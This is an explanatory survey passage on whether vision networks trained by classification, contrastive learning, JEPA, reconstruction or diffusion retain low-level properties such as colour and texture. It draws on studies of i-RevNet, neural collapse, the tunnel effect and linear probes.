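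Saxe and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to the question of background colour. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 did not. Information about all the inputs together rose during training, but information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the other 30. So a network can lose information about irrelevant properties without compressing its input overall, and a measurement of total information would not show this. Here too, the researchers calculated the information as if the layer contained a fixed amount of noise, so the fall shows only that the irrelevant signal became weak compared with that noise, not that it vanished.

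### A classifier that discards nothing until its last step

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, settled whether a good classifier has to lose information in its hidden layers. They built one that can't. Each block of i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

new a = b
new b = a + F(b)

An i-RevNet block takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small convolutional network. Since b is one of the outputs, a can be recovered by computing F(b) again and subtracting it from the other output. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and 28 − 5² gives 3. F itself doesn't have to be reversible. To shrink its maps, i-RevNet moves neighbouring pixels into separate maps instead of using max pooling as an ordinary network does, so it keeps every value.

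| Network | Reversible up to final pooling | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wide | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, compact | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The wide version matched ResNet-50's accuracy, and the compact one, which is similar in size to ResNet-50, was 2 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet validation images from the compact version's last convolutional layer with a relative error of 3 in a million, which is about the size of the computer's rounding error.

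Yet images of the same class still moved closer together with depth in i-RevNet. Nearest-neighbour classification of images from 100 ImageNet classes, tested at each block, became more accurate through the network, with a sharp jump in the last three layers. A similar test of colour, which the study did not run, might well have suggested that i-RevNet discards colour, even though every image could be recovered.

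i-RevNet is a limited example because Jacobsen and colleagues built reversibility into its architecture, so training could not remove information, whereas training can remove it in ResNet-50. i-RevNet also stops being reversible when it averages its final maps over their 49 positions, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072 before the classifier. Even before that step, very small differences in the maps' values encode much of the image. When the researchers measured how the last layer responds to slight changes in one photograph, 1,000 directions out of about 150,000 accounted for 80% of the response. The exact inverse can use the small differences that remain, but a decoder trained on an ordinary network might not detect them.

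### Joint embedding

In contrastive training, the network has to match one view of an image with another view of the same image among many candidates. In a batch of 1,000 of the five-patch images, where each view is a single patch, about 125 images share the right class and colour. A network that encodes both can narrow the choice to these, which gives a loss of log₂ 125, or about 7 bits. A network that encodes only the class has about 500 candidates left and a loss of about 9 bits. Encoding the speckle doesn't reduce the loss, because the speckle differs between patches.

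Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, state this in general form. They call an encoder f sufficient if it keeps everything that one view reveals about the other:

I(f(v₁); v₂) = I(v₁; v₂)

The shared information also limits how far the loss can fall. With K candidates, it can't go below log K − I(v₁; v₂).

Whoever chooses the augmentations therefore decides which properties the network may ignore, even though no human labels the images. If training gives each view a random colour, the views share only the class, and the minimum the network must keep drops from 3 bits to 1. If the crops overlap, they share some speckles and the minimum rises.

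Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a version of this. They divide the variables behind an image into content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. For an encoder g, an image x and its altered copy x̃, they consider the loss

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term of the loss penalises the encoder if its output changes when an image's style changes. The second rewards outputs that are spread out, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same representation. Under certain assumptions, an encoder that minimises this loss keeps all of the content and none of the style. These assumptions include that the output has exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and that augmentation can change every style variable.

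They then trained a convolutional network with a contrastive loss on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares, and decoded the properties of each scene from the network's eight output numbers. For hue, they used a non-linear decoder and reported R², the share of the variation in hue that the decoder predicted.

| How the two views differed | Object class (accuracy) | Background hue (R²) |
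|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

When cropping was the only augmentation, the network encoded the background hue perfectly but the object class no better than chance (one in seven). Adding colour distortion reversed this. Because the decoder was non-linear, the result is evidence about whether hue can be recovered, not just whether a linear decoder can read it. The same architecture with the same kind of loss can therefore keep colour or lose almost all of it, depending on whether training includes colour distortion.

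The failure with crops may occur because a small crop can miss the object but always shows some background. In a more controlled test, Tian and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits moving across photographs and trained a network to match past frames with a later one. They altered the later frame to control which properties it shared with the past frames, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen network. Digits and backgrounds each had ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%.

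| Shared by the views | Digit error | Background error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

When the views shared all three properties, a perfect contrastive encoder would have kept all three. The trained encoder kept the background and almost nothing readable about the digit, probably because the background alone was enough to match most pairs. In the five-patch image, a network could similarly learn the 2 bits of colour and neglect the class. A network needs the 3 bits in the table to reach the best possible loss, but real training can stop short of that loss.

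A property that the network discards can still be predicted from the properties it keeps if they are statistically dependent. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a decoder predicted style from the learned content with an R² of 0.07 when the two were independent, and 0.80 when content influenced style and the style variables were also correlated with one another. The link between dog breeds and lawns in real photographs could raise a probe's score for background colour in the same way.

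The theorem also relies on the term that rewards spread. Many joint-embedding methods, including DINO, lack this term and use other safeguards, such as a slowly changing teacher, to avoid giving every image the same output. *LeJEPA* (2025) criticises these safeguards as under-specified because a network can satisfy some of them and still produce degenerate representations. For such methods, the 3-bit minimum is reasonable to expect but unproven.

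Mahaut and Baroni found that DINOv2 still grouped images by colour, even though its training distorts colours and its image-level task therefore does little to reward preserving colour warmth. Its patch-level task may be part of the reason. In that task, the student and teacher networks receive the same distorted view, but some patches are hidden from the student. If the teacher encodes colour, the colour of the visible patches helps the student predict what the teacher computes for the hidden ones.

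### Predicting representations

That last condition separates DINOv2's patch task from pixel prediction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one part or view of an image from another. Since the network also produces the target representation, it can make prediction easier by leaving out details that are hard to predict. If neither the encoder's output nor the target contains the speckles, the network doesn't have to predict them. A constant representation is perfectly predictable but contains 0 bits of information, so these methods also need some protection against collapsing to one.

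In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) analysed deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear functions, in a setting where JEPA and masked reconstruction learn similar representations. They found that JEPA was biased towards features with a high regression coefficient, the slope of the best-fitting line that predicts a feature in one view from the same feature in the other.

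Two made-up features show how this differs from ordinary variance. Dappled light has a variance of 9 in the part that both views share and 27 in the part that differs between them. For the animal's outline, these variances are 1 and 0.1.

| Feature | Regression coefficient | Squared error that prediction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Dappled light | 9 / 36 = 0.25 | 9² / 36 = 2.25 |
| Outline | 1 / 1.1 = 0.91 | 1² / 1.1 = 0.91 |

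A network trained to predict pixels reduces its error more by encoding the dappled light than by encoding the outline. JEPA is biased towards the outline, because the outline in one view can be reliably predicted from the other view. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* reports that masked reconstruction depends little on a feature's regression coefficient, which measures how strongly the feature in one view predicts it in the other. The paper also finds that JEPA's bias appears only when the encoder is deep.

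Low-level properties aren't necessarily noisy, so this theory doesn't imply that JEPA should ignore them, as is sometimes assumed. The average colour of a lawn is a low-level statistic, and in undistorted views one patch predicts the colour of the next very well. The exact position of each blade of grass is unpredictable. A network with JEPA's bias could therefore keep colour warmth and drop fine detail. The analysis also covers only linear networks and concerns which features training favours, so it doesn't show that the other features become unrecoverable.

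### Reconstructing pixels

An autoencoder compresses an image into a representation and rebuilds the image from it. To rebuild the five-patch image perfectly, it must keep all 8 bits. The encoder of a masked autoencoder such as MAE needs only 3 bits, because the visible patches reveal the class and the colour but nothing about the hidden speckles. For each hidden speckle, the best guess under squared error is a medium grey, the average of light and dark.

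In practice, autoencoders don't reconstruct images perfectly, so it matters which properties they learn first. Squared error weights a property by how much pixel variance it accounts for, regardless of how much it matters for recognition. Suppose the background colour accounts for 90% of the pixel variance in our images, the speckles for 8% and the difference between a dog and a goose for 2%. A network that encodes only the background colour removes 90% of the error but can't tell a dog from a goose.

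Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found this pattern in real photographs. They split images into components ordered by how much pixel variance each explains, then trained a small classifier on only the high-variance components or only the low-variance ones. The low-variance components remained informative about the object, much more so than the high-variance ones. A deep autoencoder learned the high-variance components first and the features most useful for recognition last. That would explain why its features can keep improving long after the reconstructions look good.

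Most of the variance in a photograph comes from broad areas of light and colour, and less comes from sharp edges and fine textures. Pixel reconstruction should therefore make average colour prominent early in training, and edge density and texture complexity later, if at all. Balestriero and LeCun also argue that how training corrupts the input, for instance by masking it, strongly affects whether the features become useful. Two networks that both predict pixels may therefore keep different information.

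### Next-pixel prediction and denoising

A next-pixel predictor such as iGPT assigns a probability to every possible value of the next pixel, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true value. iGPT uses a palette of 512 colours, so giving every colour equal probability results in a loss of 9 bits per pixel. By the chain rule of probability, the losses along the sequence add up to the negative log-probability of the whole image. On average, no network can get this sum below the entropy of the images.

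In the five-patch image, the first patch adds 4 bits to the loss because the network has no earlier patches from which to predict the class, colour or speckle. Each later patch adds only 1 bit, for its own speckle, provided the network retains the class and colour from earlier patches. The total is 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 bits. If the network discards the colour, each later patch adds 3 bits and the total doubles to 16. Past speckles don't help predict later patches, so the network can discard them. The loss therefore strongly favours keeping colour but doesn't require a complete record of the image.

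Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar. To predict the next pixel of a gravel path, a network needs the brightness of the pixels just before it and the typical contrast between pebbles, which is close to what texture complexity measures. Distant details matter less. At each position, the final layer needs only the information that determines the next pixel's probabilities, because later positions draw on earlier layers. A generative model can therefore discard some information about the image in its final layer.

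A denoising network receives a clean image x with noise added, x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is its strength. The estimate that minimizes squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability given the noisy image. With very little noise, this average contains every speckle, so the network has to work out all 8 bits. As the noise grows, the speckles become undetectable before the colour does, because the colour appears in all five patches and averaging over them reduces the noise by a factor of √5. If colour and speckles have the same contrast, the colour withstands about 2.2 times as much noise. A diffusion model trains at many noise levels, so its training rewards keeping fine detail when the noise is low and broad, shared properties when it is high.

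Many diffusion models output the noise ε instead of the clean image. Subtracting this noise from the noisy input gives the clean image, but the noise is independent of the image. An accurate prediction of the noise contains almost no information about low-level statistics such as the colour of a lawn, even though the network had to separate the lawn from the noise to make it. A diffusion model may therefore hold low-level statistics in its middle layers and retain less information about them just before its output.

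### Why networks keep more or less than the minimum

Networks with the same loss can have quite different representations. Ghandikota measures how much linear-probe accuracy varies among masked autoencoders with equal reconstruction error in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*. Several features of training and architecture influence which of the possible representations a network learns.

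Cross-entropy keeps pushing classes apart even after the network classifies every training image correctly. For two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the correct class leads. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero. As the classes move apart, a detail such as the colour of a lawn can remain encoded at the same scale and still have less influence on which images are neighbours. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, the last layer maps all images of a class to almost the same point.

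Weight decay can push a network to discard a property. It shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, and only those that help to lower the loss recover. Jacobsen and colleagues trained i-RevNet with a typical setting, a decay of 0.0001 and an initial learning rate of 0.1 with momentum. At first, a weight that never affected the loss would shrink by about 0.01% per step. After all 600,000 training steps, it would be roughly one fifty-millionth of its original size. In practice the effect is weaker, partly because batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard spread and can amplify a faint signal. Even so, weight decay is the kind of pressure that could explain why a classifier drops a property it could keep without raising its loss.

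A layer's width can force a network to discard information even when the training objective doesn't require it to. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested nine convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they trained a linear decoder to take the layer's output at one position and reconstruct the patch of input that the filters cover there. In layers with filters larger than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly 100% of the variance at the start of the network. In the last such layer, it recovered 10% to 40% in seven of the networks, 66% in MobileNetV2 and 79% in EfficientNet-B0.

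Recovery depended more consistently on how many independent directions of variation entered a layer, relative to its number of output channels, than on the layer's depth. Layers with enough channels passed on almost everything at any depth. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the effect on recovery differed between architectures, so training on labels did not change recovery in the same direction in all of them.

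These scores probably overstate the loss in a whole layer. In one group of ResNet-50 layers, the decoder had to rebuild 1,152 numbers from 128. But neighbouring positions in the output cover much of the same input, so a decoder with access to all of them would have much more information about that input. The scores also don't account for the residual connections around these layers.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the next layer receives h + F(h) instead of F(h) alone. Early information about edges and colours therefore reaches later layers by default, unless a later block cancels it or other signals outweigh it. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) reports that in masked autoencoders and diffusion models these connections inject low-level detail into later layers and harm semantic features. To counter this, it gradually reduces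 the weight of the connection with depth. If each of 24 blocks multiplied the incoming signal by 0.9, for example, only about 8% would reach the end by the direct route. All four networks in Mahaut and Baroni's main comparison have residual connections, so these can't explain why two of them lost their low-level grouping. VGG-19, the exception in the follow-up with textures, has no residual connections.

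How much a layer keeps also depends on its distance from the loss. The minimum for joint embedding applies to the output that the loss compares, and the encoder before it can keep much more, as the rotation scores before and after SimCLR's projector showed. DINOv2 also has output networks of several layers between its encoder and the loss, which are removed after training. In a standard classifier, a single linear step turns the final features into label scores. Mahaut and Baroni therefore compared late classifier layers right next to the loss with late DINOv2 layers farther from it, which could explain part of the difference. Distance from the loss can't explain the result for iGPT, whose last layer is also only one linear step from its predictions.

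## How strongly the last layers of classifiers compress

Cross-entropy training keeps pushing classes apart, so a classifier might eventually map every photograph of a spaniel to the same point in its penultimate layer, whatever the background. The closer a real classifier comes to that state, the less its last layers can encode background details such as the colour of a lawn.

### Neural collapse

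Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional networks on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after accuracy on the training images had reached about 100%. Four things happened together, which they called neural collapse:

- Images of the same class moved towards their class mean, the average of their representations.
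- The class means became equally distant from the overall mean and as far apart as possible.
- The weights for each label lined up with the mean of that class.
- The network increasingly chose whichever class had the nearest mean.

Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models that learn from their own output.

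Only the movement towards the class mean concerns differences between images of the same class, such as their backgrounds. A simple way to track it is to divide the within-class variance (the average squared distance between an image and its class mean) by the between-class variance (the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean). Papyan and colleagues used a related measure:

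Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and C is the number of classes. The symbol † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that skips directions with no variation, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The table applies both measures to four images, each represented by two numbers.

| State of the layer | Dog on lawn, dog on sand | Goose on lawn, goose on sand | Variance ratio | Papyan's measure |
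|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | (3, 1), (1, −1) | (−1, 1), (−3, −1) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Nearly collapsed | (2.01, 0.01), (1.99, −0.01) | (−1.99, 0.01), (−2.01, −0.01) | 0.00005 | 0.0000125 |
| Fully collapsed | (2, 0), (2, 0) | (−2, 0), (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Background at a right angle to class | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 0.25 | 0 |

Before collapse, the dogs' mean is (2, 0) and the geese's is (−2, 0). Each image differs from its class mean by 1 in both numbers, so the within-class variance is 1² + 1² = 2. Each class mean is 2 from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 4 and the ratio is 0.5. In the nearly collapsed layer, the ratio is 10,000 times smaller, but the sign of the second number still separates lawn from sand without error. Information about the background is lost only when the ratio is exactly zero.

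In the last row, Papyan's measure is zero even though the background is easy to read. The measure includes only variation along directions in which the class means differ, and the background varies at right angles to those directions. The means of 1,000 classes span at most 999 directions, so in a layer of 2,048 numbers, such as the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, the measure leaves out at least 1,049 directions that could hold low-level statistics.

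Full collapse would discard those statistics in every sense. Each image would map to one of 1,000 points, so the layer would hold at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), all about the class. Even the best decoder could only guess a breed's usual background. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups of five. After full collapse, no classifier using that layer could name the right kind more than 20% of the time.

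Hui and colleagues then tested how closely real networks approach full collapse by training ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five collections of small images, such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images in ten classes. The variance ratio often but not always approached zero on the training images. On held-out images, which the networks had not seen in training, it stayed well above zero in every case. When the researchers increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, held-out images clustered more tightly and training images less tightly. Hui and colleagues consider full collapse on new images unlikely for standard networks, because a network would have to map continuously varying images to a handful of exact points.

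If the classifiers had trained on Mahaut and Baroni's test photographs, collapse on those photographs could therefore explain part of the decline they saw in grouping by colour.

Collapse also varies with depth. In a small experiment by Hui and colleagues, using a network with three hidden layers and 1,000 handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, starting before the training error reaches zero and continuing through the final phase of training.

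### Why training favours collapse

Collapse theory offers one reason for a classifier to drop seemingly harmless details. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the result that replacing each image's label scores with the average for its class never raises the average cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1 for one dog and 3 for another. Their average loss is 0.18. If both margins were 2, it would be 0.13. Any background detail that makes some dogs easier to classify than others therefore leaves the loss slightly higher than the averaged scores would.

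This pressure doesn't affect a detail that leaves the scores unchanged, like the background in the last row of the table. Removing that detail requires another pressure, such as a limit on the size of the features, because a number that never affects the scores adds to that size without improving them. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, cite a proof that, under certain conditions, every optimal solution is fully collapsed when training combines cross-entropy with weight decay. The proof assumes that training can set the features of each training image freely, whereas a real network has to compute them from pixels. It explains why training tends towards collapse, but can't predict how a real network will represent a new photograph.

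### The tunnel effect

In some networks, compression starts long before the penultimate layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images, then trained a linear probe on every layer to recognise the same classes. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and nearly levelled off well before the end. The paper calls the layers before this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table gives the layer at which a probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

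| Network | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CINIC-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 17 | 29 |

The tunnel layers add little accuracy, but they change the representation considerably. The researchers measured its numerical rank, the number of independent directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. The rank fell to about the number of classes in the fully connected network and VGG-19, but stayed higher in ResNet-34. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers dropped within the first 75 steps, so this compression does not depend on the long final phase of training that Papyan and colleagues studied.

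When a network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a probe for ten unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 usually performed best at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined roughly in step with the rank. The decline was smallest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Removing the residual connections from ResNets made the decline worse, which is consistent with these connections carrying early information forward.

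A related experiment suggests how large the loss can be. VGG-19 first learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, which made it forget much of the first task. A new linear classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy using the features before the tunnel. When those features also passed through the tunnel layers saved from the first task, accuracy was 56.1%.

These measurements don't show which properties faded. Variation in pose, position or shape raises the rank just as variation in colour does, and Masarczyk and colleagues didn't test these properties separately. The rank also misses weak signals that a linear probe might still read. Since variance is the square of the spread, a direction stops counting once its spread is less than about 1/32 of the widest direction's. Even a layer of rank 10 describes each image with ten continuous numbers, which could encode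 colour as well as class. The probes for unfamiliar classes show that some information became harder to read linearly, but that information may not be edge density or average colour, because telling a trout from a flatfish takes more than those.

### Which networks have a tunnel

The networks in these experiments were trained on tiny images, mostly with ten classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect holds more widely, using 64 classifiers and 8,604 linear probes. Most of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each classifier, they divided the probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets at the penultimate layer by the accuracy at the best layer. If probe accuracy was 60% at the best layer and 45% at the penultimate layer, the network retained 75%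 of its best accuracy.

On average over eight unfamiliar collections, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and four retained at least 95%. Comparisons between matched groups of networks showed which choices made a difference:

| Change | Retained without it | Retained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips during training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| 17 layers in a VGG-style network instead of 11 | 89.2% | 69.4% |
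| No max pooling in the first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-34 instead of an 11-layer VGG-style network | 87.2% | 62.8% |

The number of classes had the largest effect on this percentage in a joint analysis of all the variables. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, networks retained much more when the images came from 100 classes instead of 10. This makes sense if the tunnel removes what isn't needed to predict the labels, since predicting 100 labels requires more distinctions than predicting 10. Adding more images of each class had less effect. Raising the resolution from 32 to 64 pixels a side made almost no difference, while raising it to 128 or 224 gave a small improvement. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least.

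Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used versions of ResNet-50, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, trained on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, some with labels and some without. Most had no tunnel, but both versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B are smaller relatives of the two classifiers that Mahaut and Baroni tested. If the larger classifiers behave similarly, a classifier can stop grouping images by colour and texture while its last layers still keep nearly everything a linear probe needs to recognise unfamiliar classes.

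Harun and colleagues didn't find the large loss either when they repeated the experiment with forgotten classes using ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. Accuracy on the first task recovered further with the tunnel layers than without them, to 51.4% versus 45.6% at 32 pixels and 57.2% versus 52.5% at 224 pixels.

All of these probes used features averaged over positions, so they largely miss changes in how well a layer encodes where things are. They could detect a change in how well it encodes overall colour, if colour helps to identify a class.

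### Class separation and transfer

Networks that differ in size, depth and training images can't show how much compression comes from the objective. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the architecture and images the same and changed only the loss or its regularisation. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine variants, eight times each, and measured class separation in the penultimate layer as

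R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

R² uses cosine distances, which depend only on the angle between two representations. It is 0 when images of the same class are as far apart as any others and 1 when each class has collapsed to a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues then used the frozen features to classify images from other datasets, including photographs of cars, with a linear classifier and with a vote among nearest neighbours.

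| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear | Cars, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the standard loss) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 28.9% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 27.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 19.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 9.1% |

A standard classifier is far from collapse by this measure. Its R² is 0.349, which means that two training images of the same class are, on average, 65% as far apart as any two training images. Class separation under the standard loss peaked early in training and then fell. The remaining variation within classes is large enough that it could reflect differences in background, lighting and texture.

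The two columns for cars show the difference between prominent and linearly readable information. With the standard classifier's features, a linear classifier identified the car more than twice as often as nearest neighbours did. The last features therefore contained detail that ImageNet labels don't require, but this detail had limited influence on the distances between features. The same could be true of low-level statistics.

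As class separation rose across the nine variants, average accuracy on other collections fell, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The exception was a collection of pets, in which 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. In similarity measurements, the losses differed consistently only in the last third of the network. When the researchers retrained all the weights on the new task, the choice of loss made little difference, probably because the earlier layers still held the detail and retraining could change the later ones.

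A further experiment changed only the temperature, a setting in cosine softmax that scales the label scores. Here, more compression didn't always mean better classification:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear | Flowers, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

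Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, the network lost much of its readable detail about cars and flowers without getting any better at ImageNet. Labels alone therefore don't determine how much a classifier's last layer keeps. The results suggest a general loss of detail, which may or may not include colour. Accuracy fell both on flowers, where colour is a useful clue to the species, and on cars, where it reveals little about the model.

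Galanti and colleagues reached a more favourable view of collapse. They trained classifiers on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on new classes in few-shot tasks, where a simple classifier has to learn from only a few labelled images per class. For two classes with variances Var₁ and Var₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, they measured

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

V fell during training, both for held-out images of the training classes and for new classes. The lower it was for new classes, the better the network did on few-shot tasks. For two equally common classes and n labelled images of each, choosing the nearest class mean provably has an expected error of at most 16V(1 + 1/n). With n = 5 and V = 0.005, this bound is about 10%.

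This only appears to contradict Kornblith and colleagues, who measured clustering on the training classes, because Galanti and colleagues found the benefit on new classes. When Galanti and colleagues trained on more classes, the training classes clustered less tightly, the new classes clustered more tightly, and few-shot accuracy improved. Both results are therefore consistent with a network transferring well when its features don't fit the training labels too closely. Hui and colleagues dispute that V's decline on new images amounts to collapse, because V doesn't approach zero for a training set of fixed size.

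### Class clustering without labels

Classes can become more distinct with depth in self-supervised networks, as they do in classifiers. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, a joint-embedding method that penalises features that vary too little or duplicate one another. Clustering by class improved from early to deep layers, although the accuracy of a linear classifier on the 100 classes peaked slightly before the end of the network.

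The researchers compared the VICReg network's final features with those of a classifier of the same architecture by assigning each image to the class whose average features were nearest. This method was right for 100% of training images with the classifier's features and about 41% with the VICReg network's. On held-out images, the VICReg network did slightly better than the classifier. The classifier's much tighter clustering was largely confined to its training images.

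The VICReg network clustered distorted copies of the same photograph much more tightly. Ben-Shaul and colleagues made 100 such copies of each of 500 photographs and found that nearly all the copies lay closest to the mean for their own photograph. A classifier brings together photographs of different spaniels, whereas VICReg brings together altered versions of one photograph. Its training therefore favours ignoring the kinds of colour change the distortions introduce, but it doesn't directly favour ignoring differences in background, such as whether a spaniel is on a lawn or a sofa.

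Ben-Shaul and colleagues also compared real classes in the VICReg network with arbitrary groupings of the same images. During training, the distances between class means grew, while the variance within real classes stayed at a fairly constant fraction of the variance within arbitrary groups. Two spaniels on different backgrounds can therefore remain as far apart as before, relative to the spread within the arbitrary groups, even as spaniels move away from geese.

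## What linear probes read out about colour, texture, position and pose

Measures of collapse and rank describe how much variation remains in a layer, but not whether it comes from colour or pose, for example. Linear probes can test one property at a time, which helps show whether a classifier's last layers make low-level statistics unreadable or only less prominent.

### How to train a probe and what to compare it with

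Training a probe requires images for which the property is already known. Researchers run these images through a trained network, keep its weights fixed and record the layer's numbers, h, for each image. For a property with several categories, such as ten colours, they then fit

p = softmax(W h + b)

The probe computes W h + b, which gives one score per colour, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, to raise the probability of the correct colour. Alain and Bengio point out that this optimisation problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Researchers then test the probe on images it wasn't trained on.

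Chance is the minimum baseline for a linear probe, but raw pixels are a more informative one. Colour warmth, if defined as average red minus average blue, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe can read it perfectly from the image and no later layer can do better.

Position is different because a linear probe can fail to read it from pixels that fully determine it. Suppose an image has only two pixels, measured relative to a grey background, and an object covers one of them. The object may be lighter (+1) or darker (−1) than the background, so the possible images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for an object on the left, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for one on the right. No weighted sum separates left from right, because any weight that works for a light object has the opposite effect for a dark one. Now suppose the next layer has four units, which respond to a light left pixel, a dark left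 pixel, a light right pixel and a dark right pixel. Adding the outputs of the two left units and subtracting those of the two right units gives +1 for every object on the left and −1 for every object on the right. The layer adds no information, but it raises probe accuracy from chance to 100%.

This layer needed no training on position, so an untrained network is a useful baseline. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% in a small network for handwritten digits. A probe's high score on a trained network may therefore have little to do with the network's training.

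A probe's accuracy also depends on how many inputs it has. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs 100,352 numbers before the network averages over positions. A probe given all of these numbers but only 1,000 training images could fit even random labels and then fail on new images. To limit the number of inputs, Alain and Bengio used a random subset of each layer's outputs in Inception v3, whose early layers have a few million. For ResNet-50 they averaged over positions, which removes most information about where things are.

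Finally, a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on 25 networks to decide whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. Because photographers tend to put the object in the middle, it compared the probes with a rule that used only a patch's location. It also tested them on copies of the photographs with random textures or colours. Probes on early layers were somewhat accurate on the originals but fell to about chance on the copies. Probes on the best layers, usually in the middle of the network, remained accurate on the copies in many networks, but lost accuracy in most of the networks trained to recognise objects.

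### Position, size and pose

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) found in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* that an object's position, size and pose were easier to read from a classifier's later layers than from its earlier ones. One might expect the later layers to drop position and pose, since a classifier should recognise a spaniel wherever it sits and whichever way it faces. The three properties were also easier to read from higher areas of visual cortex than from lower ones. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that supports object recognition, from V1 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), and "category-orthogonal" properties are those that don't depend on the kind of object.

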